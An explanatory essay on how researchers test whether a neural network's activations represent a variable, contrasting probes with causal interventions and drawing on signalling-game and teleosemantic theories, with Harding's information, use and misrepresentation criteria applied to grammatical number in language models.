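# Causal tests for whether a neural network's internal activations carry a represented variable

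## Activations, variables and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers want to know what these numbers represent. For example, when a language model is partway through a sentence, its activations usually contain a record of whether the subject is singular or plural, which a simple statistical tool can detect. Detecting this record doesn't show that the model uses it to pick the next word. Showing that requires a causal test, in which researchers change the activations, let the model continue running, and observe the effect on its output.

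An *activation* is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network computes at one location inside it while processing one input. A *variable* is a property of the input that can take different values, such as singular or plural, and that the network may or may not represent.

### From a prompt to a preference

The running example is the sentence fragment "The keys near the cabinet", which takes the verb "are". The variable is the number of the subject, "keys". Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use this fragment in a set of prompts built from 47 pairs of nouns and eight prepositions. The fragment separates the number of the subject from the number of the nearest noun, because a network that matched the verb to "cabinet" would answer "is". A network that always favoured "are" would also get this fragment right, so *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization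 in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts a success only when a model picks the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The example becomes five tokens if the model's vocabulary contains each of its words whole. The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes this table for Pythia-70m, a small open model. It covers 50,304 tokens, and each vector has 512 numbers.

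From then on every token has a vector of its own, and each layer of the network updates that vector by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total as the *residual stream*. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the stream. Write h₀ for a token's embedding, and a and m for the outputs of the two parts. After two layers the stream holds

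h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂.

The equation leaves out a rescaling step that each part applies to its input. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Pythia-70m has six layers, so a five-token prompt produces 35 stream vectors, including the embeddings but not the activations inside the layers. The subject's grammatical number could be encoded in any one of these vectors, or in several.

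The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. Only the attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and each earlier one, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A final matrix maps this sum back to the width of the stream, and the result is added to the current token's stream.

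The example depends on this movement of information between tokens, because the network predicts the next token from the vector at "cabinet", while the information that decides the verb enters at "keys", three tokens earlier. Solinsky and Pakhomov propose a plausible route for such prompts, as a hypothesis to guide their search. The noun's embedding already marks its number. In some later layer, a head at the last token puts a high weight on the subject and copies its number across. The network's last step compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a plural mark raises the score of plural verb forms. They warn that a model may split number into several marks and move them through several heads.

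The scores at the end are the *logits*, one for each token in the vocabulary. The network turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. To measure a preference between two answers, Liu and Chen subtract one logit from the other. For the example, the *logit difference* is

LD = logit("are") − logit("is").

A positive value means that the network favours "are". The logit difference (LD) equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at LD = 1, "are" is about 2.7 times as probable as "is". Liu and Chen keep only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly with a difference larger than 1 in either direction, to ensure that there is a clear preference to disturb.

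The measure compares only "is" and "are", so it can look normal even when the model gives both words a negligible probability. It also reflects any other difference between the two words. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that a single pair such as "is" and "are" mixes number with the model's choice of tense and aspect ("is" and "are" also begin the present progressive), and they built their own measure from many verb pairs. The choice of nouns matters too, because one plural feature they found in Pythia-70m responded to plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than to plurals in general.

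### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. To probe for the subject's number, the researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences, saves the vector h at one chosen place for each, and labels it singular or plural. The simplest probe, a linear one, fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations at that place contain information about the subject's number.

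In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) probed BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words. At every layer, a linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural. Because the result was so uniform, it gives little evidence about which layers matter for choosing the verb.

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe's own learning rather than from what the network represents. A flexible enough classifier can memorise its training examples, or compute the variable from information that the network never combined. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. They then subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels to get a difference called selectivity. *Understanding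 AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends reporting selectivity and keeping probes simple.

Even a probe with perfect selectivity leaves the main question open, because information can be present in an activation without later layers using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a geometric example in which an activation has two parts, and the variable is readable from the first while later layers take their input only from the second. They add that this is a practical worry because activations have so many dimensions that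 some linear probe will probably pick out some simple property the network never uses.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits, i, j and k, and has three internal units. The first computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but replacing that unit's 3 with any other number would leave the output at 6.

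The same paper looked for this gap in a real network, a BERT model that Geiger and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences followed a fixed template so that a small logical model could compute the right answer step by step. The variable was the result of one of these steps, the relation between the objects of the two sentences; "odd idea", for example, is narrower than "idea". Geiger and colleagues trained probes for this variable on 12,800 examples, at many combinations of layer and token.

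They then intervened at the same kinds of places, using 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly. They paired each example with every other, which gave about a million ordered pairs. For each pair, they replaced the activation at one place with the activation from the other example and checked whether the network gave the answer that the logical model gives when only the relation between the objects changes.

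The probes found the relation at nearly every place, whether scored by accuracy or selectivity, but the interventions picked out only a few. The best of these was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object, and even there the network matched the logical model on only a subset of the examples. Passing the intervention test requires more than influencing the output. A place that fails may still affect the output in some other way, or may hold part of a variable spread over several places. The comparison therefore shows that a successful probe does little to narrow the search, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining places do nothing.

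Solinsky and Pakhomov later found a similar surplus for grammatical number itself. They split the activations of Pythia-70m into a large set of candidate features and then altered them. More features marked plural nouns than affected the verb. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding *functional* if the model uses it to make its prediction, and *spurious* if a probe can read it but the model does not use it. They also note that information must be extractable from a network's activations for the network to use it, but that being extractable does not mean it is used.

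A failed probe does not prove that a network lacks a variable, because a linear probe misses variables that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a failed probe among the misuses of probing. They recommend probes as a low-effort way to generate hypotheses for intervention experiments to test.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

A probe relies on observation, recording which activations occur with which values of the variable. An *intervention* sets all or part of an activation to a chosen value, then runs the rest of the network from there. The idea comes from two closely related accounts of causation. As Millière and Buckner summarise the philosopher James Woodward's view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes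 a system as a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of the others. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this with the *do-operator*, do(X = x).

In Geiger and colleagues' small network, observing a unit's value and setting it to that value can give different average outputs. If the three digits are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9, the output averages 13.5. Among the inputs for which the first unit holds 15, the average output is 19.5 (E[output | unit 1 = 15] = 19.5), because a high sum of the first two digits goes with a high total. Setting the first unit to 15 on every input leaves the average at 13.5 (E[output | do(unit 1 = 15)] = 13.5). The whole association comes from the digits, which feed the first unit and the output separately.

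The second quantity is hard to estimate in medicine and economics, where researchers can seldom observe everything relevant or set it at will. Neural networks avoid this problem because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, they are closed systems in which a researcher can inspect and change any value. To intervene on the example, a researcher runs the network on "The keys near the cabinet" up to the chosen place, overwrites the vector there, and computes the remaining layers as usual. This affects only later computations that depend on the overwritten vector. The effect of the intervention is the resulting change in the logit difference.

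The place of intervention matters because information can reach a transformer's output by many routes. Li and colleagues note that a clean cut between the earlier and later parts of the network includes the stream vectors of *all* tokens at one layer, so the vector above "keys" is only part of that cut. If a head has already copied the number to "cabinet", overwriting the vector above "keys" in a later layer may have no effect, even though the network used that vector earlier. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT transfers number from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, with most of the information passing through other words. Several layers may also read and rewrite the same variable, in which case changing it at one layer may not be enough.

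Most of the tests use two kinds of intervention. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, or the information it holds about the variable, to measure how far the model's preference for "are" falls. An *interchange intervention*, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a value computed on "The keys near the cabinet" with the corresponding value from "The key near the cabinet" to check whether the preference moves to "is".

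The tests have to determine whether the rest of the network uses an activation to stand for a particular variable, which is a narrower question than whether the activation affects the output or carries information about the variable. The network computes its logits from the final vector above "cabinet", so replacing that vector with random numbers would almost certainly shift the logit difference, but this would show nothing about grammatical number. Carrying information about the variable is only one of the three criteria that philosophers commonly set for representation.

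## What sender-receiver accounts require of a representation

The other two criteria are that the system uses the information and that the state can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria, which it calls information, use and misrepresentation, to variables inside a neural network. Without use and misrepresentation, the term "representation" is too broad. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal step between a network's input and output now counts as a representation.

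Sender-receiver accounts offer a way to define what it means to use a representation. On these accounts, a representation is a message from a process that produces it to a process that acts on it, and the two processes have adapted to each other.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic model in *Convention* (1969) with an example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church could see whether the British army was coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere, on the opposite shore, could not, but he could ride out and warn the countryside. They agreed that one lantern in the steeple would mean land and two would mean sea.

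The model consists of states of the world, signals and acts. The sender sees the state and follows a rule that assigns a signal to each state. The receiver sees only the signal and follows a rule that assigns an act to each signal. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the simplest version, in which exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses that act and 0 otherwise.

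Lewis called a pair of rules a *signalling system* if the act always matches the state. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would work equally well if both players switched, so nothing about the lanterns themselves fixes their meaning. A player who switched alone would do worse. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver always performs the act that suits the most likely state. Neither player can gain by changing alone, but the signal carries no information.

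Lewis's players are rational and know a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce signalling systems without either, and so can simple learning. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes a learning process that needs only urns and coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls for the possible signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the possible acts. Each player draws a ball to decide what to do. If the act fits the state, both add another ball of the colour they drew to the urn they used. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process provably converges to a signalling system with probability one.

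Success is less certain in other versions of the game. When one state is much more likely than the other, some of Skyrms's model populations evolve towards pooling. With three equally likely states, some populations end up using one signal for two states. A process that rewards success can therefore settle on a code that leaves out distinctions the receiver could have used.

### How much information a signal carries

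Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. If land and sea are equally likely at first, one lantern raises the probability of land from 0.5 to 1. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. For the information in one signal about all the states, Skyrms averages these logarithms, weighting each state by its probability given the signal. Averaging again over the signals gives the *mutual information* between the signal S and the world state W:

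I(S;W) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_w p(w|s) log₂ [p(w|s) / p(w)].

The same formula with acts in place of states gives I(S;A), the information that the signal carries about what the receiver will do.

A signal can carry the maximum information about both the state and the act while every act is wrong. If Revere had misremembered the code, the lanterns would still have indicated the army's route and which warning he was about to give, but the warning would have been false. Similarly, a network could encode the subject's number perfectly and pick the wrong verb form every time. Skyrms concludes that successful transmission also requires the receiver to act as it would if it could observe the state directly.

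### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan developed a closely related theory in 1984, in which the two roles are the producer and the consumer of a representation. It belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that derive what a state represents from its function, and its function from a history of selection. For Millikan, content depends mainly on the consumer. A signal's content is the condition under which the acts it prompted succeeded in the past, and that success kept the producer and consumer working as they do. For Karen Neander, content depends on the producer, and is the feature that the producing mechanism has the function of responding to.

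The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. Millikan holds that the signal in the frog's brain means food, while Neander holds that it means something small, dark and moving. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that neuroscientists have known for decades which part of the brain drives the snapping, yet the dispute about what the signal means continues.

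Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relies on *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system brings about robustly, under varied conditions, and that some process has stabilised because of their consequences. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, stress that on Shea's account this process can be learning or design as well as evolution, so the theory can apply to artificial systems. The producer supplies a state that carries usable information, and the consumer's use of that state helps to explain how the system performs its task. Whether the state represents correctly then explains whether the system succeeds or fails.

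In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith favour neither the sender nor the receiver, since each behaves as it does partly because of how the other behaves. They argue that once someone has described the sender's and receiver's rules, what those rules achieve and why they persist, no further fact determines which relation between signal and world is the real meaning.

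*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content precisely enough to calculate each. A signal's *informational content* is the probability of each state given the signal. Its *functional content* includes only the states in which acting on the signal gives both sender and receiver a higher payoff than they could get without signals. A signal has functional content only if some selection process is keeping the sender's and receiver's rules in place.

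In one of their examples, there are three equally likely states and only two signals. The sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds to it with an act that has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Without signals, the receiver's best act would have payoffs of 2, 0 and 10 in the three states, an average of 4. The payoff from responding to the signal exceeds that average only in state 1. The signal's informational content is therefore "state 1 or state 2", but its functional content is "state 1".

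Functional content can also be false. In a model of courtship from the same paper, high-quality males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males send it a third of the time. Half of the males who send it are of low quality, so the information it carries doesn't settle whether a sender is of high quality. But a female who accepts a sender gains only if he is of high quality. The signal's functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false when a low-quality male sends it.

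### Carrying information and controlling the act

Mutual information can't distinguish a signal that the receiver acts on from one that merely accompanies that signal, and probes have the same problem. *Signals that make a Difference* (Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, 2017) demonstrates this with a simple organism whose internal channels are either ON or OFF. The sender detects a cue W in the environment and sets channel S1 to match it. The receiver reads S1 and sets the act A to match. As a by-product, the sender also copies the value to another channel, S2, which never reaches the receiver.

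The cue is ON with probability 0.2. Since W, S1, S2 and A always agree, both channels carry the same information about the act:

I(S1;A) = I(S2;A) = 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits.

Statistical controls don't help, because once an observer knows the value of either channel, the other adds nothing. Calcott and colleagues therefore measure mutual information under intervention. They put a hat on a variable to show that an experimenter has set it, and define the *average control* of a channel S over the act as

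I(Ŝ;A|Ŵ) = Σ_w p(w) Σ_s p(s) Σ_a p(a|ŝ,ŵ) log₂ [p(a|ŝ,ŵ) / p(a|ŵ)],

where p(a|ŵ) = Σ_s p(s) p(a|ŝ,ŵ). The experimenter holds the world in one state and sets the channel to each of its values as often as the channel normally takes that value. The inner sums give the information that these settings carry about the act, and the outer sum averages the result over world states.

For S1, suppose the experimenter holds the cue OFF and sets S1 to ON in 20% of trials and OFF in the rest. The act follows S1 and not the cue, so it is ON with probability 0.2, which gives 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.72 bits. Holding the cue ON gives the same figure, so the average control of S1 is about 0.72 bits.

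When the cue is held OFF, the act is OFF however the experimenter sets S2. The probability of OFF is 1 whether or not we know the setting, so the setting gives log₂(1/1) = 0 bits about the act. When the cue is held ON, the act is always ON, and the result is again zero. S2 therefore has no control over the act, even though it carries 0.72 bits about it.

These totals match the paper's, but the paper's intermediate ratios do not follow from its probabilities. It gives 1/0.8 for the effect of switching S1 to ON, as if the act were normally ON with probability 0.8. The correct ratio is 1/0.2. For S2 it gives 0.8/0.8, although the act is never ON while the cue is OFF.

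In the paper's second example, both channels reach the receiver. S2 now leads to an intermediary, which passes on an ON signal only if another cue, W2, is also ON. The receiver acts if it gets an ON signal by either route. Suppose W2 is always ON and the original cue is ON half the time, so each channel carries 1 bit about the act. If the experimenter holds the original cue OFF, S2 stays OFF, the act follows S1, and S1 has 1 bit of control. If the experimenter holds the original cue ON, S2 stays ON and triggers the act regardless of S1, which then has no control. S1 therefore has 0.5 bits of control on average, and so does S2 by the same reasoning.

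The average hides how the result depends on which cases are tested. If an experimenter tested only cases in which the cue was ON, switching off either channel alone would change nothing, so both would seem unused, even though switching off both would stop the act. Trained networks also contain this kind of redundancy, so the choice of inputs can determine whether a carrier seems to matter.

In a third example, W2 determines which channel gets through. If W2 is ON 99% of the time, the formula assigns 0.99 bits of control to S2 and only 0.01 to S1, though each still carries 1 bit of information about the act.

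Average control, like mutual information, doesn't distinguish a receiver that does what S1 indicates from one that does the opposite. Both would give 0.72 bits, so an experimenter has to check the direction of the effect as well as its size. Biologists do this with playback experiments. In 1980, Seyfarth and colleagues played recordings of monkeys' alarm calls to other monkeys when no predator was around. Artiga emphasises in *Signals Are Minimal Causes* that such a call has to cause the reaction that would be right if the predator were there, not just any reaction.

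### Layers as senders and receivers

Lewis's players were people, but Skyrms also applies the model to parts of a single organism, as do Planer and Godfrey-Smith. In a network, the signal is the value of a *carrier*, the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable.

| Role | Lantern code | Model completing "The keys near the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| State | Army comes by land or sea | Subject is singular or plural |
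| Sender | The sexton | Layers before the carrier |
| Signal | One or two lanterns | Value of the carrier |
| Receiver | Revere | Layers after the carrier |
| Act | The warning | Preference for "is" or "are" |
| What shapes the rules | Rational choice | Training |

In the network, we can measure average control by keeping the prompt fixed, setting the carrier to values it takes on other prompts, and recording the preference between the verbs. Like S2, the unit with an output weight of zero in Geiger and colleagues' small network would have no control.

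Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim about representation. A state may carry information, it may hold useful information in a usable format, or the system may use that information. A linear probe addresses the first two levels, while the third usually calls for an intervention. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research questions. The sender-receiver mapping is a claim about the third level, and it faces several objections.

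#### Whether a cut between layers is a real boundary

Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a receiver is "not just everything downstream" of a supposed representation. The clearest senders and receivers are separate organisms with their own interests, and the signal between them is passive and takes little effort to produce. Neurons fit this description less well because they transform activity as well as passing it on. The layers of a neural network have the same problem. Each layer receives from earlier layers and sends to later ones, and a researcher can divide the network into sender and receiver between any two.

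Baker and colleagues reply that "user" needs no deep meaning and does not require an inner observer. The user of a representation is whatever process takes it as input and performs the task in question. If the task is to recognise an object, each layer can count as the user of the previous layer's output, and if the task is to navigate, the user may be the whole system.

The reply removes the mystery but makes receivers easy to find. Almost every activation in a network feeds into later layers, so the evidence for representation has to come from what those layers do with it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith's view, that systems fit the model to different degrees, seems more useful for choosing where to test. An attention head that copies the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet" has a recognisable source and destination, which an arbitrary cut through the residual stream lacks. The boundary between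 sender and receiver is clearer still when separate models exchange activations.

Artiga adds a further restriction, using saliva as an example. The salivary glands release saliva when food arrives, and digestion depends on it, yet saliva doesn't represent food. According to Artiga, this is because saliva supplies part of the mechanism of digestion, whereas an alarm call triggers a response the hearer could already make. Similarly, if later layers of a network worked properly only while some activation stayed within a certain range, erasing that activation would disrupt the choice of verb even if it had nothing to do with grammatical number.

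#### What fixes the function

Teleosemantics requires a history of selection, and training is the obvious candidate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. The paper also notes that, unlike random mutations, training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference matters little for sender-receiver accounts, because Planer and Godfrey-Smith accept that signalling can be stabilised by reinforcement learning, imitation and even rational choice, which isn't random either. Training fits Lewis's assumption of a shared payoff unusually well, because it normally adjusts earlier and later layers to reduce the same loss.

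*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that teleosemantics presupposes the kind of system whose origin needs explaining, because it explains content by pointing to organised downstream use. A network with random weights has no such organisation. Skyrms's urn model partly answers this, since a code forms between players who start without one, but the game assigns the roles of sender and receiver in advance. The objection has less force against tests on a trained network, whose later layers already respond to activations in definite ways.

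A dependence on history limits what intervention tests can establish, though. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person created accidentally by lightning. On Landau and Keren's reading, Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states would have no settled content at first and would acquire it through learning and feedback. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would pass every intervention test that the trained model passes, but would lack its functions. Interventions can identify an activation's effects, but which of those effects are its function depends on how the network came about, or on the task the researcher wants to explain.

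Knowing a feature's training history may not settle what the feature represents. Training rewards predicting the next word, and verb agreement is only one part of that task. The feature in Pythia-70m that responded to plural nouns for people might have the function of marking plurals, which it does incompletely, or of marking groups of people. Baker and colleagues accept that the choice between such functions depends partly on how researchers describe the task.

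Yetman doubts that content should depend on success. Someone who always lines up a map's north with the south on their compass will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information enable robust behaviour related to the variable, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. A network that consistently chose the wrong verb could then still represent number. This gives testers a reason to report separately whether the output depends systematically on the carrier and whether that dependence helps the network get the answer right.

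#### Whether a by-product can be a signal

Evolution produced both channels in Calcott and colleagues' first example, but only S1 made the organism fitter. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, which they adopt, there was selection *for* S1 but only selection *of* S2. Nothing receives S2, so one could object that it isn't a signal. Calcott and colleagues reply that unread channels belong in the model because later evolution may connect them, and that an outside observer, such as a predator, can already exploit the information in S2.

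A researcher with a probe is, like the predator, an external user of the state. Baker and colleagues allow for such users, and say that what a state represents can depend on who uses it. For example, a security system can use brain recordings to identify a person, whatever the activity means within the brain. A probe can therefore turn an activation that the network doesn't use into a signal for the researcher without making it a signal for the network.

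Biologists call the opposite case a *cue*, in which the receiver has evolved to respond to something that did not evolve to produce that response. Cues should be rare in a network whose layers all train together, because once later layers depend on an activation, training also adjusts the layers that produce it. They become more likely when engineers freeze a trained network and add new layers on top. The new layers may learn to use a by-product of the original training, and an intervention would correctly show that they use it, but not that the original network did.

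## Turning the requirements into an experiment

A researcher can read every number that a network's later layers compute, but can't tell from those numbers which variable the layers respond to. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, addresses this by turning the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation into conditions that a researcher can check with probes and interventions.

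### The three criteria

Harding starts from a network and a task, defined by a set of inputs, D, and a measure of how good each output is. Choosing one activation to study divides the network in two. The *upstream system*, the sender, turns an input x into the activation h(x), and the *downstream system*, the receiver, turns h(x) into the output. If x is "The keys near the cabinet", h(x) could be the stream vector above "cabinet" after the third layer. The researcher leaves the vectors above the other tokens unchanged.

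The variable, Z, has a finite set of labels, such as singular and plural. A claim about representation concerns the whole collection of activations that the network produces on the task, written h(D). One vector by itself carries no information, just as one lantern means nothing without a code. Harding's criteria for saying that h(D) represents Z are:

- **Information:** h(D) carries information about Z.
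- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** h(x) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input x.

Harding offers these three requirements as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions for representation. Rival theories can adapt them, including theories that emphasise the consumer of a signal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the stronger claim that any pattern of activations that meets all three is a representation.

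A probe is enough to test the first criterion. The probe g_Z takes an activation and gives a probability for each label. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, measured on new inputs. On average, this loss can't be lower than H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activation is known. Therefore

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. But Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) warn in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* that a higher decoding score for one variable than for another doesn't prove that the activity carries more information about the first, because the decoder may have missed more of the information about the second.

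### Removing the information

To test use, the researcher reduces the information that h(x) carries about Z, leaves the rest of h(x) alone, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding measures the information in a single activation by how certain a probe is about Z, whether or not the probe is right. The probe's uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction, H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If an intervention lowers that probability to 0.6, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits.

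In symbols, an intervention a replaces h(x) with a(h(x)). It meets the *ablate condition* for Z if

H(g_Z(a(h(x)))) > H(g_Z(h(x)))

for every successful probe g_Z in a set G_Z. This set contains the probes that are plausible stand-ins for the way the downstream system reads Z. In words, the intervention must make every one of these probes less certain about the variable.

The *control condition* protects other variables. An intervention meets it for a variable Y if

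D_KL(g_Y(h(x)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(x)))) ≈ 0

for every successful probe in the corresponding set G_Y. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose Y is the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", and a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.90 before the intervention. If the probability is 0.88 afterwards, the divergence is about 0.003 bits, which is close enough to zero. If it falls to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits, and the intervention has clearly disturbed the other noun.

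An *ablate intervention* for Z meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other variable. According to Harding, the network uses the information about Z on input x if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing the information about grammatical number leaves 50% on each, the output is worse in the expected way, because the model can no longer choose between them. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

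An intervention can produce the expected change for the wrong reason. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". An intervention aimed at grammatical number makes the two equally likely, as predicted. But it has also scrambled information about the sentence's structure, so BERT may no longer be able to identify which noun is the subject. The researcher would discover this only through the control condition.

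Another check is to run the intervention on inputs where the variable is irrelevant. For example, the verb after "The keys near the cabinet will" is "be" whether the subject is singular or plural. If removing number makes the model worse at this prompt, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

### Correcting a misread word

The ablate condition makes the probes less certain, while the *modify condition* moves them towards a chosen answer. For a target distribution q over the labels, an intervention meets it if

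D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(a(h(x)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(h(x)))

for every successful probe in G_Z. A *modify intervention* also meets the control condition for all other variables. When the target is the true label, Harding calls it a *correct intervention*. The activation h(x) misrepresents Z if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

Harding's example is a version of BERT trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, which wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher picks a carrier, such as the vector at the position of "waltzes" in one layer, and trains several probes to predict part of speech from it. If the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, that carrier has no error to correct, and the researcher has to test another carrier or drop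 the explanation.

Suppose instead that a probe gives "noun" a probability of only 0.2. The true distribution puts everything on "noun", so the divergence is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits. Raising the probability to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.15 bits. Harding suggests finding a suitable change by gradient descent, which alters the vector in small steps to reduce

CE(p_Z, g_Z(h′)) + Σ_Y λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′)).

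Here h is the original vector, h′ the altered one, p_Z the true label distribution, and CE the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The first term pushes the part-of-speech probe's output towards "noun". The others penalise changes in the outputs of other probes, such as one for the part of speech of "danced", and each weight λ_Y sets how strongly changes for variable Y are penalised.

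The researcher then runs the rest of BERT from h′. The explanation holds for this carrier only if BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. However, the probability could also rise because the change has this effect on every sentence. To check, the researcher can push "waltzes" towards "noun" in "She waltzes across the room", where it is a verb. This should lower the probability of "grammatical".

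Copying in the vector for "waltzes" from another sentence would be simpler, but it might not correct anything. As Harding points out, the researcher would have to assume that the network represented the word correctly there.

Calling the verb reading a mistake also assumes that the variable is part of speech. BERT might instead use a category of its own that groups "waltzes" with the verbs, and then it would have sorted the word correctly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, accepts that a more complicated description can fit a network's errors exactly. On this view, a network can misrepresent something only if we have reason to prefer a simpler description that fits it less well, perhaps because simpler descriptions predict better. Correcting one misjudged sentence gives little reason for that preference,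 but correcting many in the same way would give more.

### Probes as stand-ins for the receiver

These conditions all refer to probes, but the claims are about the downstream system. If the later layers consisted of a probe for grammatical number followed by a rule for choosing the verb, a researcher could change the probe's reading directly. But real layers handle many variables at once and contain no such separate part. Harding therefore treats probes as proxies for the ways the downstream system *could* decode the variable, and requires the conditions to hold for all the probes.

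The experimenter must also decide which probes belong in the set. Harding proposes two provisional constraints: a probe should be linear, and no smaller probe of the same type should do at least as well. There is not yet a complete definition. If G_Z omits the way the network reads number, an intervention can have the intended effect on every probe without changing what the network reads, which produces a false negative. Nullspace projection, for instance, removes only what linear probes can read. Incomplete sets for other variables can produce a false positive. Harding argues that research on probes gradually narrows the options. Control tasks, for example, exclude probes that can memorise random labels, on the assumption that later layers don't read variables by memorising.

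No experiment can check every plausible probe. Harding recommends training several and treating them as a sample, which takes little extra compute because the network doesn't have to run again. Another option is a "dropout probe", which Tucker and colleagues trained on activations with randomly chosen entries set to zero. Since it can't rely on any one copy of the variable, it is more likely to detect all the copies. A larger sample helps less if all the probes are of one type, because they may all miss the same things. The probe that guided an intervention is a poor test of whether the intervention worked, so experimenters should reserve some probes for checking.

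The control condition is the hardest to meet, because it covers every other variable. Harding suggests several approximations:

- Choose the variables that appear in any plausible rival explanation, and include too many rather than too few.
- Prefer the smallest change to the activation that does the job, which gives some protection to variables nobody thought of.
- Compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.
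- Use inputs on which correlated variables come apart.

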